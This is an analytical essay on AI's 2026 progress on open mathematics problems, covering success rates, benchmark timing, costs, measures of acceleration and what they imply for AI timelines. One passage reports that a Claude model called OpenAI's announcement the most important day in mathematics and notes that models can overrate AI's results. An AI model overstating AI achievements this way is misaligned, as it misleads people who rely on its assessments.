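Without the list, it is also hard to predict how many problems the same model would solve with more attempts. If it had a 9.3% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, ten attempts at every problem would solve 1 − 0.907¹⁰ ≈ 62% of them. But if it always solves the same 372 problems and never the others, ten attempts would solve no more than one attempt does. The true figure for ten attempts is probably between 9.3% and 62%.

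Nobody can work out success rates by subject either without knowing how many problems OpenAI posed in each. If it posed 1,000 problems in combinatorics and 50 in algebraic geometry, ten solutions in each would mean success rates of 1% and 20%. Testing Litt's prediction that AI would remain much stronger in some areas than in others requires comparing these rates.

The reported computing time also leaves out failed attempts. An average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. If each failed attempt also took three hours, the total would be 12,000 hours for 372 solutions, or about 32 hours per solution. If each failure took ten hours, the figure would be about 100 hours per solution. These larger figures are more useful than the three-hour average for planning work on a new list of problems.

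One count suggests that the model solved more than just easy problems. thezvi cites a Proof of Atlas tally in which the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, or 18%. If all 500 were among the 4,000, the model did more than twice as well on them as on the rest, where it solved about 8%. Famous problems may suit AI because they have clear statements and a large literature, but OpenAI may also have tried harder on them. Most solutions came from a single prompt, and the zeta function result was one of the few that did not.

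### Did benchmark success come first?

The table lists the best scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 alongside the dates of three results on open problems. The first two scores are for the original Tier 4 problems and the last two are for the corrected ones.

| Tier 4 score | Date | Unit distance (20 May) | Navier–Stokes (8 September) | Riemann (20 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | October 2025 | 7 months later | 11 months later | 13 months later |
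| 31% | January 2026 | 4 months later | 7½ months later | 10 months later |
| 88% | June 2026 | about a month earlier | 3 months later | 5 months later |
| 98% | September 2026 | 3½ months earlier | same week | 2½ months later |

The first major open result therefore came before Tier 4 was saturated. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) confirms that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that saturated Tier 4, in the same week as the Navier–Stokes proof. Benchmark scores near 100% came too late to warn anyone of the first important research results.

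Errors in the benchmark made its scores understate what models could do. When the unit distance result appeared, the published Tier 4 record was 38%, but GPT-5.5, which was already in use, later scored 73% on the corrected problems. These scores also came from public models, whereas the unit distance conjecture was disproved by an internal model, whose Tier 4 score may have been higher still.

Results on easier tests did give a short warning. Models had scored above 94% on the MATH dataset more than 16 months before the unit distance result, and reached Olympiad gold standard ten months before it.

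These dates also mark different levels of success. A first major result takes only one proof, and a company can try many problems to get it, whereas saturation requires a model to solve nearly everything. A fairer measure of the delay is the time between a given success rate on Tier 4 and the same rate on open problems. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025 and 13% in October 2025. OpenAI's model reached about 9% on open problems in October 2026, which puts the delay at roughly 12 to 15 months.

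That estimate is rough because it compares a public model's single attempts with a stronger internal model's work on a list nobody else has seen. But GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026 leads to a similar estimate, because models had already exceeded 3% on Tier 4 when that tier launched 14 months earlier.

Neither measure supports the view that AI would succeed on benchmarks many years before it contributed to research. Some of the experts surveyed in September 2025 had cited scores below 10% on Tier 4 as a reason to doubt that AI would soon help with a Millennium Prize Problem. Models were indeed weak at Tier 4 problems then, but they were solving open problems only about a year later.

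Even accurate descriptions of AI's limits were outdated within months. Alberto (2026) recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that Litt had judged January's models to be at about the level of a contest problem, a judgement that no longer held by May. In July, Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Many of the papers OpenAI released less than three months later were over 100 pages long.

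### Problems that nobody had asked about

Claude Fable, which had been in use since June, solved six of OpenAI's ten August problems. Alpöge gave it a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five of them within 24 hours. In ordinary chat sessions, other users got both Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist. For these problems, AI was able to find a proof before anyone used it to do so, which means the date of a discovery can be later than when AI became capable of it.

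These later solutions make Fable look better than it would on a fresh list, because OpenAI's announcement had already identified ten problems that a model could solve. Finding such problems is a large part of the work. In October, a stronger model solved only about 9% of a list that nobody had filtered for solvable problems.

Older models also failed on some of the same problems. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the quantum parallel repetition theorem in 2016, tried GPT-5.5 on the full version about a month before OpenAI's announcement, and it made little progress. One attempt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the untapped ability went back only one generation of models.

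Elliot Glazer, who led the FrontierMath project, suspected that Astra was not a large jump beyond Sol and attributed the August results partly to OpenAI working hard to get the most out of its model. He considered o3 and Sol the real jumps. Giving Sol the same problems and budget would have tested this, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

The wording of a prompt can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who solved several Erdős problems with public models, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were. OpenAI's October prompts told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Mathematicians who simply asked a chatbot about a famous conjecture may therefore have underestimated the chatbot.

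The tokens for the ten August solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, whereas an OpenAI researcher estimated that the Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried in August without success. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that there were some, but said the company had not spent much on any of them.

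A forecast of when AI will solve a particular problem is partly a forecast of when a company will pay for a serious attempt. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumours were wrong. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had instead solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Without the rumours, the Navier–Stokes proof might have come weeks or months later from the same technology.

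Future counts will also depend on such decisions. OpenAI's mathematical advisers asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and OpenAI refused. If it had agreed, the number of published discoveries could have fallen even as the models improved.

### Measuring the pace

The number of announcements shows that AI solved many problems, but not whether mathematics as a whole sped up. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* tried to measure this with five lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up before the recent results. AI had helped solve two of the listed problems in 2026, the Jacobian conjecture and one problem on Ben Green's list of 100. It had also helped solve half of another problem on Green's list, the question of whether non-sofic groups exist. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

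A list the size of Green's can reveal only a very large acceleration within a year. Mathematicians resolved 13 of its problems from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. By August 2026, they and AI systems had resolved two more and half of another. The earlier rate implies about 1.2 resolutions in eight months and roughly a 13% chance of three or more. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, had no AI solutions.

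METR also tracked the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had together lowered it by 0.0024, to about 2.3713, and METR saw no sign of acceleration. Two months after that assessment, OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as the previous six combined. METR had described the record correctly, but the jump could not be predicted from its smooth trend.

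Preprints are more numerous than solved problems, so they show a change sooner. Mathematicians posted 377 combinatorics papers in January 2026 and 743 in July, compared with an average of 368 a month in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI also rose sharply over the spring and summer.

Both figures measure activity, which is only loosely related to discovery. A mathematician may acknowledge AI after using it only to polish the text, or may hide that AI wrote a proof. Thomas Bloom complained about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Competition can also affect when papers appear. Just before the October release, mathematicians rushed out AI-assisted work because they feared OpenAI would publish the same results first.

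After the October release, some people tried to measure the importance of the results instead of their volume. thezvi's analysis of the "Mathocalypse", as it calls the event, quotes an experiment in which a user asked two AI models to rank the discoveries of the past three years. In the rankings, 81% of the discoveries came from that day's release, although the figure was 59% for Claude Fable 5.1's top 100. The gap shows how unstable such rankings are. Models can also overrate AI's results. When a Claude model called OpenAI's August announcement the most important day in mathematics, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman replied that it was far from that.

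Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician whom METR quotes as an extreme case, predicted in August that AI would soon prove more than 1,000 conjectures a month. He expected at least a million by the end of the year, and solutions to about 99% of current questions. Starting from 1,000 in August, the monthly total would have to grow more than fivefold every month to reach a million by December. In October, OpenAI's strongest model still failed on about 90% of the problems it tried. Naskręcki was right about the direction but much too optimistic about how far AI would get in four months.

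### From mathematics to general timelines

In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single new discovery. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

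The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. On 27 November, in the podcast debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. The two men's forecasts may differ partly because they use different milestones, since AI could surpass experts in every field years before companies had automated all the work.

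The best argument for generalising from mathematics to AI research is that researchers can check results in both. A computer can verify a proof, and a researcher can measure whether a change to a program makes it run faster. As thezvi argues, much of AI development can be measured in this way, so the training methods that worked for mathematics could work there too. If AI then speeds up its own development, it might soon make similar progress even in subjects where answers are hard to check.

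Discovery has also accelerated in computer security, which gives this argument some support. METR found that the number of reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the same METR analysis. It tracked seven easily checked measures of algorithmic efficiency, and none showed a clear acceleration by August. One was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which is close to the work Patel expects AI to take over. AI had contributed five improvements, but these made up a fairly small share of the total progress. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

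Matrix multiplication was also one of the seven, and its sudden improvement in October weakens this evidence a little. But that result was a theorem, and thezvi knows of no case in which the new method is faster in practice, so it is better evidence about mathematics than about engineering.

METR suggests other reasons for the difference. People may have spent far more on searching for security flaws than on searching for faster algorithms, and AI companies may keep their best improvements secret. If secrecy is the main reason, progress inside the companies could already be much faster than it appears from the public record. If AI is worse at finding faster algorithms, Patel's forecast is probably too early.

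Another reason for caution is that AI may be best at combining existing ideas. Noahpinion, in *The end of the age of heroes*, reports the view that language models excel when the pieces of a solution are scattered across the literature but still cannot produce truly original ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof fits this view because it completed a strategy that two mathematicians had developed over several years. AI would have less to combine in fields with a thinner literature, or where missing information must come from slow experiments.

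Some mathematicians doubt that this limit will last. Litt, who had conceded a major bet about AI's abilities by August, wrote that models still could not do certain kinds of high-quality research but that he expected this to be "a matter of (not too much) time". In July, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI, predicted that AI would "very shortly" be better than people at everything professional mathematicians now do. Many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for the article that quoted him, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, still expected AI to complement their work. Those interviews predate the Navier–Stokes proof, the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.
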